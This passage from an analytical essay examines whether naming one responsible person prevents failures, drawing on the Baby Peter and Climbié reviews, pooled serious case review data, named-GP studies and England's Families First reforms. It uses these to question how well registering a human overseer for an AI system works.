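Independent medical experts later said that any doctor who sees children should have recognised abuse, but a consultant from the trust that ran the clinic thought the doctor's response was reasonable given what she knew. The doctor and the social worker did not speak before, during or after the appointment. The social workers were waiting for a specialist opinion that their theory of the case had shaped.

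### When colleagues leave it to someone else

Naming one worker may also make other people less careful, because they can assume that worker is looking after the child. Neither review states this as a general finding, but Jones describes two professionals or teams who left the next step to others.

When the police heard about the injuries of 1 June, they decided against a joint investigation. They let the social worker investigate and call them in if she thought they had a role. Jones wrote that the police "did not do their duty" and pointed out that the social worker had no training in criminal investigation. This is the clearest example in either review of an agency standing back because a named worker was there.

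The GP's case is more ambiguous. On 26 July he thought Peter was in a "sorry state", but he alerted nobody. He assumed that others would share his concern and be better placed to act, and he knew that Peter would see a specialist within days. Jones does not say that the GP had the social worker in mind, so the idea that her presence reassured him is an inference. He may have been relying on all the professionals around the family. Experiments on shared monitoring try to isolate that effect.

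The specialist who saw Peter on 1 August told his mother to take him to the GP or to A&E if he was still miserable the next day. She said she already had a GP appointment, but then rang the social worker, and they agreed that she need not keep it because the specialist had seen him. The GP had relied on the specialist, the specialist on the GP, and the social worker on the specialist. The mother missed the appointment on 2 August, and Peter died the next day.

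From June, Haringey also relied on the family friend to make sure that Peter's mother was not alone with him, with a childminder covering some of the daytime. The 2008 reviewers worried that this arrangement gave staff in all the agencies "false confidence". The paediatrician thought the friend was a foster carer, and so was readier to trust the care Peter was receiving. But nobody had assessed whether the friend would put Peter's safety before her friendship with his mother.

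Some colleagues did stay alert. A childminder rang the social worker about a bruise, and in July the hospital's emergency department told the council that Peter had been there. Detectives repeatedly asked for the date of the legal meeting and pressed the team manager and the chair of the review conference, but this did not speed up the meeting. Their efforts achieved little because the decision belonged to the children's service.

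In the Southport case, police officers stepped back although nobody had taken responsibility for the risk. Peter's case shows that colleagues can also step back when someone has. Testing whether naming a worker makes colleagues more likely to step back would require comparing many similar cases with and without a named worker.

### Who lost their jobs

After Victoria's death, Haringey suspended and disciplined several junior social services staff, while some of its most senior officers were moving to other posts. Laming said this example of managerial accountability did not impress him much.

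The consequences after Peter's death reached more senior people. By then Parliament had created the post of director of children's services, which Shoesmith held in Haringey. According to Community Care's timeline, she was out of the post on 1 December 2008, and a panel of councillors sacked her a week later. The Court of Appeal ruled in 2011 that the process had been unfair. The council's leader and its cabinet member for children resigned. In February 2009 the General Medical Council suspended a GP who had seen Peter more than a dozen times, and in April Haringey dismissed a social worker and three other people.

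When the government published the two reviews, the children's minister said this was "not about apportioning blame" (Public Finance, *Baby P Serious Case Reviews published*, 2010). BBC News' *Baby Peter 'was failed by all agencies'* opens by attributing Peter's death to the incompetence of almost every member of staff who had met him.

Jones called the practice of most of the staff incompetent. He also wrote that almost all the staff wanted to protect Peter, and that most of their counterparts elsewhere would probably have responded the same way. If he was right about that, dismissing the people involved would not have prevented the next case.

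### Munro's systems approach and Laming's managers

In *A systems approach to investigating child abuse deaths* (2005), Eileen Munro, a social policy academic at the London School of Economics, made the general case against ending an investigation once it finds an individual at fault. Munro points out that accident investigators used to accept human error as a sufficient explanation. They would find that a technician had overlooked a warning light or a pilot had misread an instrument, and conclude that the right decision would have prevented the disaster.

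Munro and two colleagues turned the systems approach into a method for case reviews in *Learning together to safeguard children*, a guide from the Social Care Institute for Excellence. They observed that reviews kept finding the same problems and making similar recommendations. Reviewers using their method ask how a worker's surroundings made a mistaken decision seem sensible at the time. Munro then led a government review of child protection, which reported in 2011. Current guidance still calls for a systems approach.

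Haringey's written guidance told staff to try family and friends before using a foster placement, and made no exception for suspected abuse. Managers followed this guidance when they sent Peter to stay with his mother's friend. The team that took over his case was also piloting a therapy that emphasised parents' strengths, although Jones found no evidence that it directly affected the decisions. A replacement worker would have had the same guidance and managers, and a similar caseload.

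In a passage quoted in *Responding to the deaths of children known to child protection agencies*, Munro also described how blame helps everyone else by making social workers the people who can "bear the guilt for the disaster". An organisation that would rather not examine its own decisions can use the person registered as an AI system's overseer in the same way.

The systems approach has its own weakness, because an explanation spread across a whole organisation can excuse everyone in it. Laming heard several such excuses from people at the top of the organisations. Some witnesses said "no one ever told me". The chief executive of Brent, another council that had dealt with Victoria, described his role as "strategic". Haringey's former chief executive said that, apart from the question of resources, he could not think of anything else he could have done. Laming replied that it was the managers'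 job to know what was happening at their own "front door".

Laming and Munro agree on more than this suggests. Laming blamed "widespread organisational malaise" and directed most of his criticism away from the front line. They differ in emphasis, since Munro's method is meant to explain a failure, while Laming wanted people to be held accountable for it. He called for a clear line of accountability from top to bottom, with no doubt about who was responsible at every level.

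Laming considered a national child protection agency but rejected it, partly because no agency's responsibilities are "subordinate to another" and a dedicated team might blur them. Fulford, 23 years later, preferred a single agency or structure. Under Laming's rule, a hospital that named a radiologist to watch its AI tool would also have to name the manager who sets the radiologist's workload and the executive who can withdraw the tool, and each would answer for their own part.

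## What hundreds of reviews show when they are pooled

The deaths of Victoria Climbié and Peter Connelly and the attack in Southport each became a national scandal, so they may not be typical. Since 2001 the government has commissioned researchers to read large numbers of serious case reviews and report what they have in common. Nine of these analyses cover 1998 to 2019, and Dickens and colleagues wrote the last one and an overview of the series. If shared responsibility is what fails children, the pattern should be visible across so many cases.

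### How researchers pool the reviews

The first two analyses each used a sample of 40 reviews, because nobody kept a central record of how many the local agencies had held. From 2003 the researchers could trace nearly every review, and the seven later analyses together cover more than 1,700 cases, including 293 from 2011–14, 368 from 2014–17 and 235 from April 2017 to September 2019.

Each analysis covers some cases in more detail than others. For *Learning for the future*, Dickens, Taylor and colleagues (2022) drew on the councils' notifications for all 235 of the 2017–19 cases, which supply basic facts such as the child's age and the type of harm. They had the finished report for 166 cases and recorded whether each one mentioned features such as domestic violence or a parent's drug use. They then chose 49 reports for close reading. The chapters on particular themes drew on smaller, overlapping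 groups of reports: 12 for neglect, 23 for professional practice, 28 for listening to children and 10 for sexual abuse within the family. The 2014–17 team had 278 reports for its 368 cases.

The researchers picked the 49 reviews for what they could reveal about a theme, not at random. Close reading of such a sample can explain how a heavy workload leads someone to miss a sign, but it can't establish how often that happens.

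Most of the percentages in the series describe families. In 2017–19, reviewers mentioned domestic violence in 55 per cent of cases, mental health problems in 55 per cent and poverty in 49 per cent. Even these figures depend on what reviewers thought worth recording. Poverty had been mentioned in 35 per cent of cases in 2014–17, and Dickens and colleagues can't tell how much of the rise came from poorer families and how much from a change in reporting style. They mostly use "frequent" or "regular" instead of numbers when describing professionals' conduct, and the overview doesn't give the share of cases in which responsibility was unclear.

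The national Child Safeguarding Practice Review Panel has kept its own count since the new system began in 2018. In the year to March 2024 it received 330 rapid reviews and 82 local child safeguarding practice reviews. The Panel called the 330 "serious incident notifications" when it announced the figures, but a minister's written answer, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Children* (2025), gives 405 notifications and 330 rapid reviews. Deaths made up 46 per cent of the Panel's total, and babies under one made up 36 per cent.

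Even the total number of incidents is uncertain. The Child Safeguarding Practice Review Panel warns in its *Annual Report 2023 to 2024* that councils probably leave some incidents unreported. Community Care's *Number of reported child deaths or serious harm cases down* reports that notifications fell from 456 in 2022–23 to 338 in 2024–25, and that the government could not say whether fewer children had come to harm or councils had become less likely to report it. An episode of The Safeguarding and Domestic Abuse Sector Podcast, *The Child Safeguarding Practice Review Panel Annual Report 2024–25* (2026), puts the fall in notifications at 21 per cent. The government's figures imply about 17 per cent for that year, so the two percentages may be based on different counts.

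### Most of the children had an open case

In 2017–19, 57 per cent of the children had open cases with children's social care when they died or came to serious harm. Another 19 per cent had closed cases, and 23 per cent had never been known to the service. An open case should have an allocated worker, although the percentage doesn't show how many of those workers had just arrived or were about to leave. The lack of an assigned worker therefore can't explain most of these cases, and Peter Connelly's case, where a social worker was already in charge, was not a rare exception.

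Councils open cases on the children they worry about most, so those children would make up a large share of the deaths even if their named workers were preventing many other deaths. That share therefore doesn't show that a named worker makes no difference.

Dickens and colleagues report that 40 children died or suffered serious harm while on a child protection plan in 2017–19, out of 168,640 who became the subject of one during the period. That is about one in 4,200, and they conclude that plans generally protect children well. The Department for Education counted roughly one serious incident notification for every 35,000 children in England in 2025. The two rates cover different years and don't measure quite the same thing, but the rate for children on plans is more likely to be higher because councils choose children at greater risk than because plans are dangerous.

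A low rate of harm among children on child protection plans is encouraging for naming a lead, but nobody can separate the effect of the name from the effects of the rest of the plan. Each plan puts a social worker in charge, and also brings regular visits, conferences between agencies and the threat of court proceedings. According to the overview, children just below the threshold for a child protection plan are a greater concern. They have a "child in need" plan, which offers support with less formal oversight, and may be at particular risk of serious harm.

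### What goes wrong in the work

Poor information sharing recurs throughout the series, but the researchers' explanation for it has changed. The first analysis found that staff were afraid of breaking data protection law. The 2011–14 team thought the deeper problem was a professional and political culture that put privacy ahead of children's safety. In the 2017–19 analysis, Dickens and colleagues shifted the emphasis from sending information to understanding it. They argue that professionals need to "translate" what they know for colleagues in other disciplines, because a fact that alarms a doctor may mean little to a housing officer. They also found that workload had reduced the time for these conversations.

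Computer systems can make the gap harder to notice. Dickens and colleagues warn that a shared electronic record can give false reassurance that someone has received and understood information. The sender sees that the message has gone and assumes nothing more is needed. Sending every message to one named person would settle who should read it, but that person would still need the translation.

Unclear responsibility is less prominent than the argument for a named overseer would suggest. The overview's summary of recurring messages covers assessments, seeing and hearing the child, relationships with families, curiosity, cooperation and information sharing, decisions, challenge between professionals, and supervision, but not the lack of one responsible person. Safeguarding Network's *Persistent safeguarding themes from the CSPR panel* sets out the ten "persistent themes" that the Panel published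 in 2026, and the lack of one responsible person isn't among those either. The closest themes are "when cases become 'stuck'" and "stepping back safely".

Unclear responsibility could be part of several of the listed themes. The overview mentions staff who don't know whom to inform, families who move across agency boundaries and reorganisations that break up established teams. Still, the claim that three decades of reviews identify divided responsibility as the main cause is an interpretation, not the conclusion their analysts drew.

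The 2017–19 analysis also found that professionals often disagreed about how serious a risk was, or whether a case met the threshold for action, and left the disagreement unresolved. Typically one agency had information that pointed to danger, and the others did not accept or understand it. Someone had raised concerns about the child but couldn't persuade the people with the power to act. The 2003–05 analysis had already found that staff hesitated to challenge other professionals because they lacked confidence, knowledge, experience or status. A junior employee named as an AI system's overseer would be in the same position.

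The researchers treat supervision, workload and staff turnover as connected. In cases of child sexual exploitation, the 2011–14 team listed staff shortages, high turnover and inadequate supervision among the reasons assessments were late or incomplete. A supervisor is supposed to test a worker's fixed ideas. For example, a worker who believes a child is neglected may not consider that someone is also hitting the child. Dickens and colleagues point out that supervisors are likely to be under great pressure too.

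"Professional curiosity" is the reviews' term for testing what one is told instead of taking it at face value. The term first appears in the 2005–07 analysis, though earlier teams criticised the lack of it in other words. Workers need families to trust them, and families will soon tell less to a worker who doubts every answer. In the 23 reports on professional practice, staff were reluctant to question a parent's account or ask more about the child, both because of their workload and because of their relationship with the parents.

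Keeping the same worker on a case looked like the remedy for lost history in Southport, but it has a drawback. The 2014–17 analysis found workers who had become too familiar with a family or too hopeful about it. A small improvement in one area distracted them from other dangers. A long-serving overseer remembers more than a new one but may have stopped asking some of the questions a newcomer would ask.

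"Hidden males", men whom services know little about, were a theme in 30 per cent of 60 rapid reviews in the Child Safeguarding Practice Review Panel's *Q4 rapid review analysis*, which covers incidents from January to March 2026. A quarter of a century earlier, the first national analysis had identified missing information about fathers, stepfathers and partners as a problem.

### Referrals, thresholds and alert fatigue

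The term "alert fatigue" comes from hospitals, where prescribing software and bedside monitors produce the warnings. Hospital researchers can measure the effect because the computer records each warning and what the clinician did next. Child protection has no comparable record of what workers paid attention to, and its researchers use their own terms for related problems.

One of those terms is normalisation. Dickens and colleagues found in 12 reports on neglect that, where neglect was common, professionals had come to see it as unremarkable or had stopped noticing it. This resembles alert fatigue in that repeated exposure dulls the response, but these professionals were exposed to families' living conditions rather than a stream of messages. The researchers also inferred the dulling from accounts written after the harm.

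The volume of work certainly grew. The national figures collected by Dickens and colleagues cover referrals, section 47 enquiries (formal investigations) and protection plans.

| Year | Referrals in the year | Section 47 enquiries in the year | Protection plans on 31 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 572,700 | 72,100 | 26,300 |
| 2010 | 603,700 | 87,700 | 39,100 |
| 2015 | 635,300 | 160,150 | 49,690 |
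| 2019 | 650,900 | 201,200 | 52,300 |

Between 2004 and 2019, referrals rose by 14 per cent and investigations almost tripled. Councils opened about 13 investigations for every 100 referrals in 2004 and 31 in 2019, so they seem to have become readier to act at this stage. These numbers don't fit a simple story in which tired staff ignore more and more reports.

The benefit of the extra effort is less clear. Between 2010 and 2019 the number of investigations rose by 129 per cent and the number of children on child protection plans by 34 per cent. Investigations are counted over a year and children on plans on a single day, so dividing one by the other does not give a success rate. But the gap suggests that a growing share of investigations ended without a plan, much like hospital alarms that need no action. We can't tell from these totals whether social workers became less careful as a result.

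The evidence that thresholds rose is stronger for family support than for investigation. The National Audit Office calculated that government funding for English councils fell by 49 per cent in real terms between 2010–11 and 2017–18. Councils protected their most acute services and cut preventive ones such as children's centres. A council could therefore read every report about a family that caused repeated low-level concern and still not help them.

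Professionals who report concerns notice this. Dickens and colleagues list reasons they might keep information to themselves, including a discouraging response the last time and the knowledge that there are no services to meet the need. Staying silent for these reasons is closer to a sensible judgement about a service that has run out of capacity than to fatigue, although it looks like fatigue from outside. Better-designed alerts or a more attentive overseer might help with fatigue, but they would not restore a service that the council has cut.

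Staff can also miss the seriousness of repeated minor concerns when they judge them one at a time. The national analyses criticise help that only follows incidents, where agencies open and close a case without good evidence that anything has changed. Safeguarding Network similarly warns that incidents recorded separately can look less serious than their combined effect on the child. One person who follows the whole sequence has an advantage here over a different duty officer each time, and this is among the better arguments in this literature for a named worker.

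More sharing can also make urgent reports easier to miss. Suppose a team has 50 hours a week to read reports and receives 100 of them, five of which are urgent. Each report gets half an hour. The police and schools then start passing on every minor concern, and the team receives 500 reports a week, six of them urgent, with six minutes to read each. The extra sharing has brought in one more urgent report, but the team may miss more than one of the other five.

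How often this happens is harder to establish. The warning about false reassurance is consistent with it, and so is the safeguarding file that a school sent about the Southport attacker and his new school left unopened, but these examples don't give a rate. Volume is also not the only explanation, because a single file can go unread on a quiet day. Dickens and colleagues observe that referrals and investigations jump after a child abuse scandal, so the public reaction to one missed warning can mean that the next one arrives among more referrals.

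### What a collection of bad outcomes cannot show

Every case in these analyses ended in death or serious harm, and there is no comparison group of similar families whose children were safe. Even a very common warning sign may be nearly useless for prediction, because it could be just as common in those families.

In an invented example, ten of 100,000 children known to social workers die from abuse in a year. Eight of the ten lived with domestic violence, so a reviewer who reads their files will correctly report that it was present in 80 per cent of deaths. But if 20,000 of the 100,000 children live with domestic violence, only one in 2,500 of them dies. Social workers who treated domestic violence as a prediction of death would be right about eight children and wrong about 19,992.

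In this example, two of the 80,000 children without the sign died, or one in 40,000, so the children with the sign still face 16 times the risk. That could justify offering their families more help, but not removing 20,000 children from home.

The reviewer can't tell from the ten files alone whether children who lived with domestic violence were at higher risk. If 80,000 of the 100,000 children lived with it, the death rate would be one in 10,000 in both groups, with eight deaths among the 80,000 and two among the other 20,000. Domestic violence would then not help predict which children die. The ten files would be the same in both versions, because the only difference is in the survivors' files, which nobody reviewed.

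The same reasoning applies to failures of practice. Poor information sharing may recur in reviews because it helps to cause deaths, or because it is common everywhere. Dickens and colleagues note that other research and inspections find similar problems in assessments and information exchange. They take this as a sign that reviewed cases are not entirely unusual, and so can teach something about normal practice. But if ordinary cases have the same weaknesses and mostly end without serious harm, the weaknesses explain less about the cases that do end in serious harm. An organisation that studied only its AI incidents, and found that responsibility had been shared in most of them, would also have to check how often it was shared in the systems that worked.

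The reviewed cases are not a complete set of bad outcomes either. Deaths caused directly by maltreatment led to a steady 28 or so reviews a year until 2017. Most of the variation in the yearly total came from cases where local agencies had discretion over whether to hold a review, such as serious injuries and deaths in which abuse was only part of the background. In 2011–14 larger councils held fewer reviews per head of population, possibly because their child protection workload left less capacity for optional ones. In 2014 a national panel of independent experts complained of "a deep reluctance" to hold reviews, and suspected that some agencies proposed other kinds of investigation to avoid having to publish.

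Hindsight bias adds to the difficulty, because a reviewer knows which entries in the file to look for. The social worker had the same entries among many others, on a day with other families to visit. Dickens and colleagues think that case reviews have fed "an illusion of simplicity and predictability", because from a distance the families look alike and the danger looks obvious. But in many similar families, nobody kills or seriously injures a child.

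The law also expects social workers to tolerate some risk. A court can place a child in care only if the child has suffered or is likely to suffer significant harm, and only if an order is necessary. Children will therefore "quite properly" stay in homes where there is some danger, and occasionally a child will die as a result. A reviewer who works backwards from the death can easily mistake a reasonable decision for a failure.

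Hindsight has little effect on findings about whether a clinic sent a letter or whether anyone opened it, but it has much more effect on a reviewer's claim that a competent person would have seen what the letter meant. The reviews are therefore a better guide to how information travelled than to whether someone should have predicted the outcome.

Pooled reviews can also disprove a sweeping claim without a comparison group. The many open cases in the national analyses show that appointing a responsible worker is not enough to keep a child safe. Testing the more modest claim, that appointing one makes harm less likely, requires data on children who had such a worker and comparable children who did not.

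### The same lessons again

Critics have complained for years that case reviews keep repeating the same lessons. In a 2009 progress report, six years after the Climbié inquiry, Laming told the authorities, "NOW JUST DO IT". A government-commissioned review by Wood in 2016 called the serious case review a "discredited model". Wood found that the recommendations were predictable or banal, calling for better information sharing or more curious inquiry without requiring any particular person or organisation to act.

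The number of recommendations became a problem. Reviews in the 2009–11 analysis made an average of 47 each. If that average held for all 178 cases of the period, local agencies received more than 8,000 recommendations in two years. Critics called this "recommendation overload". Later reviewers made fewer recommendations. A sample of 33 reports from 2017–19 averaged ten each, though some made none and one made 23.

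Munro's government review explained how reasonable recommendations can do harm in combination. The reforms were often well designed individually, but the accumulated rules turned managers' attention towards compliance and away from the needs of particular children. The government responded by cutting its main guidance from 390 pages to 97. Parton, a social work academic, then found that the shorter version linked to 45 other documents totalling 3,500 pages.

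Many reviews were also poor. Ofsted rated 14 of the 41 it assessed in 2007–08 as inadequate. By 2010–11 it rated only six of 117 that way, though some local professionals thought it was judging the written report rather than what anyone had learned from it. The independent panel complained in 2014 that weak reviews ignored the roles of fear, exhaustion and overwork. Dickens and colleagues were struck by how often reviewers had the faults they criticised in social workers, failing to ask why things had happened and giving little sense of the child's daily life.

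One remedy critics proposed was making recommendations specific and measurable, and addressing them to someone in particular. A rule that every case, or every AI system, must have a named person easily meets these criteria. According to the national analyses, manageable workloads and supervision that tests a worker's assumptions matter more, but they cost more and are much harder to check.

Dickens and colleagues defend the reviews in part, arguing that the old problems keep returning because they are hard, not simply because nobody listened. A professional who hesitates to phone a colleague may be unsure whether the information matters, worried about breaching someone's privacy or afraid of losing the family's trust over a mere suspicion. Telling that person again to share information removes none of these obstacles. They also think that some of the reviews' recurring slogans did damage.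 Repeated calls to "challenge" parents, for instance, can encourage confrontations that alienate them.

Some reviews also led to local changes. After one, an area offered hotel staff, taxi drivers and the licensed trade free training in recognising and reporting sexual exploitation. Nearly 100 safeguarding practitioners and managers described work of this kind at two online events in 2022. Their accounts are evidence of effort more than of results, since they worked in the system they were describing. They also warned of "information overload" as staff tried to absorb the lessons. A participant in an earlier workshop was harsher, and saw little evidence of lasting change and "a huge industry" built around the reviews.

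The effect of reviews has remained hard to measure under the national Panel. IFF Research's *child safeguarding impact report* (2025), which the Panel commissioned, aimed partly to advise the Panel on how to evaluate its impact in future. Powell's *Persistent themes in safeguarding reviews* reproduces the Panel's introduction to its ten themes of 2026, which concedes that they "are not new". The Panel calls dealing with them "a shared responsibility" for practitioners, managers, leaders, local partnerships and itself, and does not propose to put one person or agency in charge.

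## What happened when public services named one person

Pooled case reviews can't show whether naming a worker makes harm less likely, because they leave out children who came to no harm. Some national policies provide better evidence. From April 2014, the National Health Service required family doctors' practices in England to give every patient aged 75 or over a named doctor. Slightly younger patients had no such right at first, so researchers could compare the two groups, including the many patients for whom nothing went wrong.

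### A named doctor for every patient over 75

Most practices have several general practitioners (GPs). Until 2004 each patient registered with one GP, but since then patients have registered with the practice. Policymakers worried that continuity of care (seeing the same doctor over time) was declining. Earlier research had linked better continuity to fewer hospital admissions.

The 2014 contract between the NHS and GP practices introduced the "named accountable GP". This doctor was supposed to provide continuity of care and be accountable for coordinating the patient's health and social care (Lloyd and Steventon, 2016, *Effect of Named, Accountable GPs on Continuity of Care*). The practice told the patient the doctor's name, usually by letter, and noted this in the medical record. Patients could still see any other GP in the practice.

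*The impact of a named GP scheme on continuity of care* (Tammes, Payne and colleagues, 2019) used a random sample of 27,500 patients from 139 practices, all aged 65 to 84 in 2012. Excluding those who turned 75 during the study left 9,682 older patients who came under the scheme and 12,115 younger ones who initially did not. The study compared continuity in the two years before April 2014 with the two years after. If the scheme worked, continuity should have improved among the older patients relative to the younger ones.

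Their measure, the Bice–Boxerman index, runs from 0 to 1 and gives the chance that two of a patient's consultations, picked at random, were with the same doctor. For example, a patient who saw one GP three times and another twice has ten pairs of consultations. Four of those pairs are with the same doctor, so the patient scores 0.4.

Practices had notified 65 per cent of the older patients by the end of June 2014, the original deadline, and 97 per cent by April 2016. Continuity still fell, from 0.434 to 0.403 among the older patients and from 0.422 to 0.397 among the younger ones. After adjusting for chronic illness, deprivation, practice size and other differences, the researchers estimated the difference between the two changes at −0.005 (95 per cent confidence interval −0.014 to 0.005). The interval includes zero, so the scheme had no detectable effect. Even the upper end would be an improvement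 of only about 1 per cent on the older patients' starting score.

### Why emergency admissions rose

The scheme was also meant to keep older people out of hospital, but the share of older patients with at least one emergency admission rose from 19.9 per cent in the first two years to 26.2 per cent in the next two. The share among younger patients, calculated from the study's totals, rose less, from about 11.6 to 13.6 per cent. After adjustment, the odds of an admission rose 19 per cent more in the older group, with a confidence interval from 7 to 33 per cent.

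Tammes and colleagues call the cause of the difference in admissions unclear, so we can't conclude that named doctors put people in hospital. The scheme was supposed to work through continuity, but continuity fell by about the same amount in both groups and so can't explain the difference. The scheme might have acted in some other way. For instance, GPs might have looked more closely at their named patients and found illnesses that needed hospital treatment, but the researchers had no data on this.

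The way Tammes and colleagues chose their sample may have produced part of the rise. They included only patients who were still alive at the end of the four years, so none could have been within two years of death during the first period, but some may have been in their last months during the second. People near the end of life often need emergency care, and more of the older group would have been at that stage. The researchers mention the survival rule only as a limit on how widely their results apply.

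Both groups also grew older during the study, and two more years usually affect someone of 80 more than someone of 68. The statistical model adjusted for diagnosed conditions, but diagnoses don't fully measure frailty. In April 2014, when named GPs were introduced, practices also began a separate scheme for patients at high risk of an unplanned admission.

### A comparison at the 75th birthday

Barker, Lloyd and Steventon had already studied the same policy in 2016, in *Effect of a national requirement to introduce named accountable general practitioners*. They used regression discontinuity, a method that avoids most of these problems by comparing people just above and just below a cut-off, in this case age 75. Health tends to worsen with age but doesn't suddenly change at 75, so if continuity of care jumps at exactly that age, the most likely cause is something that starts then.

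The researchers used the records of 255,469 patients aged 65 to 85 in 200 practices. The share with a named GP rose from 3.5 per cent just below age 75 to 79.8 per cent just above it. Because this rise was about 76 percentage points rather than 100, they divided any jump in the outcome at 75 by 0.76 to estimate the effect on patients who got a named GP because of their age. For example, a jump of 0.01 in continuity would imply an effect of about 0.013.

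Having a named GP had no detectable effect on how consistently patients saw the same doctor. The measure was the share of a patient's contacts that were with the GP they saw most often, so three contacts out of five with the same doctor would score 0.6. The estimated effect of a named GP on this score was 0.00, with a confidence interval from −0.01 to 0.02. The numbers of GP contacts and specialist referrals did not change detectably either.

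Cholesterol tests did drop at 75, by 0.05 per person, but probably because of something other than the named GP, possibly the annual health check that patients of that age were already entitled to. Barker and colleagues ran the same comparison on the year before the policy began and found a drop there too.

This study covered only nine months. It left out the patients at highest risk of an unplanned admission, who may have had the most to gain, because they got a named GP at any age. The records gave only the year of birth, so the researchers excluded everyone who turned 75 in 2014 and estimated what happened at that age from younger and older patients.

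The Department of Health told the GPs' magazine Pulse that nine months gave the scheme little time to show its benefits. A GP representative, Dr Cundy, called it "an evidence based policy failure". The later cohort study weakens the department's defence because it had two years of data after the change. However, the government had extended named GPs to all ages in April 2015, so many of the younger patients in that study got one too. This could have hidden a small benefit, although named GPs mostly provided general oversight for patients under 75.

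### Why the name changed so little

The scheme changed less than its title suggests. Most practices' computers already listed a GP for each patient, left over from the system used before 2004. According to Tammes and colleagues, the main change was that patients now learned that GP's name. Practices didn't have to choose the doctor a patient saw most often, but they had to make a reasonable effort to meet a request for a particular GP.

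The policy also did not change how appointments were booked. Patients who rang up could still get whichever doctor was free, and their named doctor might work part-time or have no appointments left. The same contract raised practices' core funding from £66 to £74 per patient a year, but Barker and colleagues note that practices received no detailed guidance on changing how they worked. The Health Foundation, the charity where the researchers worked, suggested trying other approaches, such as changing how receptionists handle bookings or dividing large practices into small teams of doctors.

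Both studies measured whether patients kept seeing the same doctor, but neither could identify which doctor was the named GP. Nobody measured whether named GPs felt more accountable or checked more carefully that referrals had gone through. The results are therefore strong evidence that announcing a name does little for continuity when the daily work stays the same, but much weaker evidence about giving someone a job and the time to do it. A company that registers an overseer for its AI system but still sends the system's error reports to a shared inbox would likewise be announcing a name without changing the daily work.

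### Two lead practitioners

England's current child protection reforms do more than name one person. The government launched the Families First for Children pathfinder in 2023, partly in response to the national review of the murders of Arthur Labinjo-Hughes and Star Hobson, and ten council areas are testing it. It splits the job of the lead practitioner, the one professional who coordinates several agencies' work with a family, into two roles.

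The family help lead practitioner works with the family, coordinates its support and is its single point of contact. When there are concerns about significant harm, a lead child protection practitioner, who is an experienced social worker, oversees the decisions. Under national guidance, the child protection practitioner doesn't hold cases, so the family help practitioner stays with the family throughout.

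Verian and National Children's Bureau's *Families first for children pathfinder Phase 2 implementation and process evaluation report* (July 2026) includes interviews held in March with 19 senior leaders and 14 families in five of the ten areas. The leaders consistently described the family help role as well embedded in council services. Families liked having one person who knew them. One parent said that their son, who has ADHD and finds new people difficult, was slowly opening up to a worker who had stayed with them. In the GP scheme, by contrast, the named doctor might never see the patient.

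"Well embedded" means that the role exists and that managers think staff understand it, not that children are safer. The leaders were partly judging their own work, and the evaluators found the families through the councils. Many families never replied, and those who did may have had better experiences. The evaluators did not interview front-line staff in this round, although they had been included in the first phase, reported in Verian's *Families first for children pathfinder implementation and process evaluation report*.

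The designers wanted staff from other agencies to take the family help role when they were best placed to do it, but the evaluators found few examples. Health and education staff were short of time and unsure what the role involved. The evaluators also reported uncertainty about accountability and risk. An education leader described "a lot of angst" about someone from education taking on the role. The council's own staff therefore hold most of these posts, even where a teacher or nurse might know the child better.

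The lead child protection role was less settled. Some areas had agreed when the practitioner should take charge of a decision. In others, leaders were unsure whether the practitioner held cases, worked directly with the family or only supervised. They were also unsure how accountability worked when several agencies contributed to a decision but legal responsibility stayed with the council. National bodies interviewed separately raised similar doubts about thresholds, handovers and authority. With two named people, a worsening case has to pass from one to the other at the right moment, and each may think the other has already acted.

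Where the role was working, colleagues in family help could ring the lead child protection practitioner for a second opinion or a joint visit without starting a formal investigation. In areas with well-established multi-agency child protection teams, police and health staff worked in the same team as the practitioner. A council leader said information that used to take days to assemble now arrived quickly. But the evaluators also found better cooperation in areas without mature teams, and credited it to routine contact, shared offices and earlier conversations. These changes may explain as much of the improvement as the named roles do.

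### What the June 2026 standards ask for

The interviews took place before the Department for Education's *Lead Child Protection Practitioner standards* (2026) appeared in June. The standards set out the minimum knowledge and skills for the role under four headings: identifying significant harm, engaging families during formal investigations, judging how likely harm is, and planning and overseeing the response.

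Parts of the first standard seem written in response to the case reviews. Practitioners should test whether a parent's explanation of an injury is plausible, and consider its timing and any delay in seeking help. They should make sure that the people who need relevant information receive it and understand what it means. They also decide whether to investigate jointly with the police. If the police don't wish to proceed, the practitioner should record the reasons and tell everyone involved why they still suspect significant harm.

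This would have been useful in Peter Connelly's case, where the police left the June injury to his social worker. But the practitioner still can't make the police investigate. The standards describe what a capable person should know and do. They are not yet legally binding, though the department is considering making them so. The multi-agency teams become a legal requirement in 2027, and every area should have one by March of that year. The department's training programme for the role doesn't start until that autumn, so some people may hold the post for months before they can be trained on it.

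The evaluators planned to use national pupil data to measure the pathfinder's effect on outcomes such as repeat referrals and the number of children in care. They expected results in autumn 2026 at the earliest, and none appear to have come out by early December. As with named GPs, the government extended the policy before anyone had measured its effect, beginning a national rollout in April 2025 with £2.4 billion over three years.

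The government chose the first three areas because their children's services were already strong, so they might have done better than other councils even without the reforms. All ten areas introduced the new roles at the same time as the multi-agency teams and the meetings that involve the wider family in decisions, so, as with child protection plans, it will be hard to separate the effect of naming a lead from the effects of the other changes.

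### The director who answered for Haringey

Parliament passed the Children Act 2004 after the Climbié inquiry. Section 18 requires a council to appoint a director of children's services, as Obiter J (2011) notes in *Sharon Shoesmith wins her appeal*. This made one named person at the top of the organisation responsible for education, children's social work and some other services. Because every council had to have a director, there is no comparison group to show whether the post made children safer. The courts did have to consider how a council and a minister may treat the person who holds the post.

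Employment Cases Update's *Shoesmith v Ofsted & Others* (2011) reproduces the Court of Appeal's judgment. Sharon Shoesmith, Haringey's first director, had been a teacher, a schools inspector and the borough's director of education, but had no background in social work. Haringey therefore gave day-to-day responsibility for safeguarding to her deputy, Cecilia Hitchen, who had that background. This was sensible, since few people are expert in both education and social work, but it meant that the person accountable for child protection relied on someone else's understanding of it.

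On 12 November 2008, the day after the trial over Peter's death ended, the Secretary of State, Ed Balls, ordered an urgent inspection of Haringey. Such inspections normally took five months, but he wanted a report by 1 December. The inspectors skipped the stage at which a director could comment on the draft. Their report criticised both managers and front-line staff in social care, health and the police, but did not name anyone.

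In a private meeting with Balls on 1 December, the inspection team did name Shoesmith. One of them said she "has got no grip" and relied on a deputy who was not up to the job. Balls removed her from the statutory post within hours, and Haringey dismissed her a week later without notice or compensation.

A High Court judge rejected her challenge, though with "a lurking sense of unease". He thought a hearing before the minister would not have changed the outcome. The Court of Appeal disagreed. It held that Balls had given her no opportunity to put her case, that the urgency did not excuse this, and that a fair procedure might have led to a different outcome. It also found Haringey's procedure unfair. It dismissed her claim against the inspectors and expressed no view on whether she deserved to lose her job.

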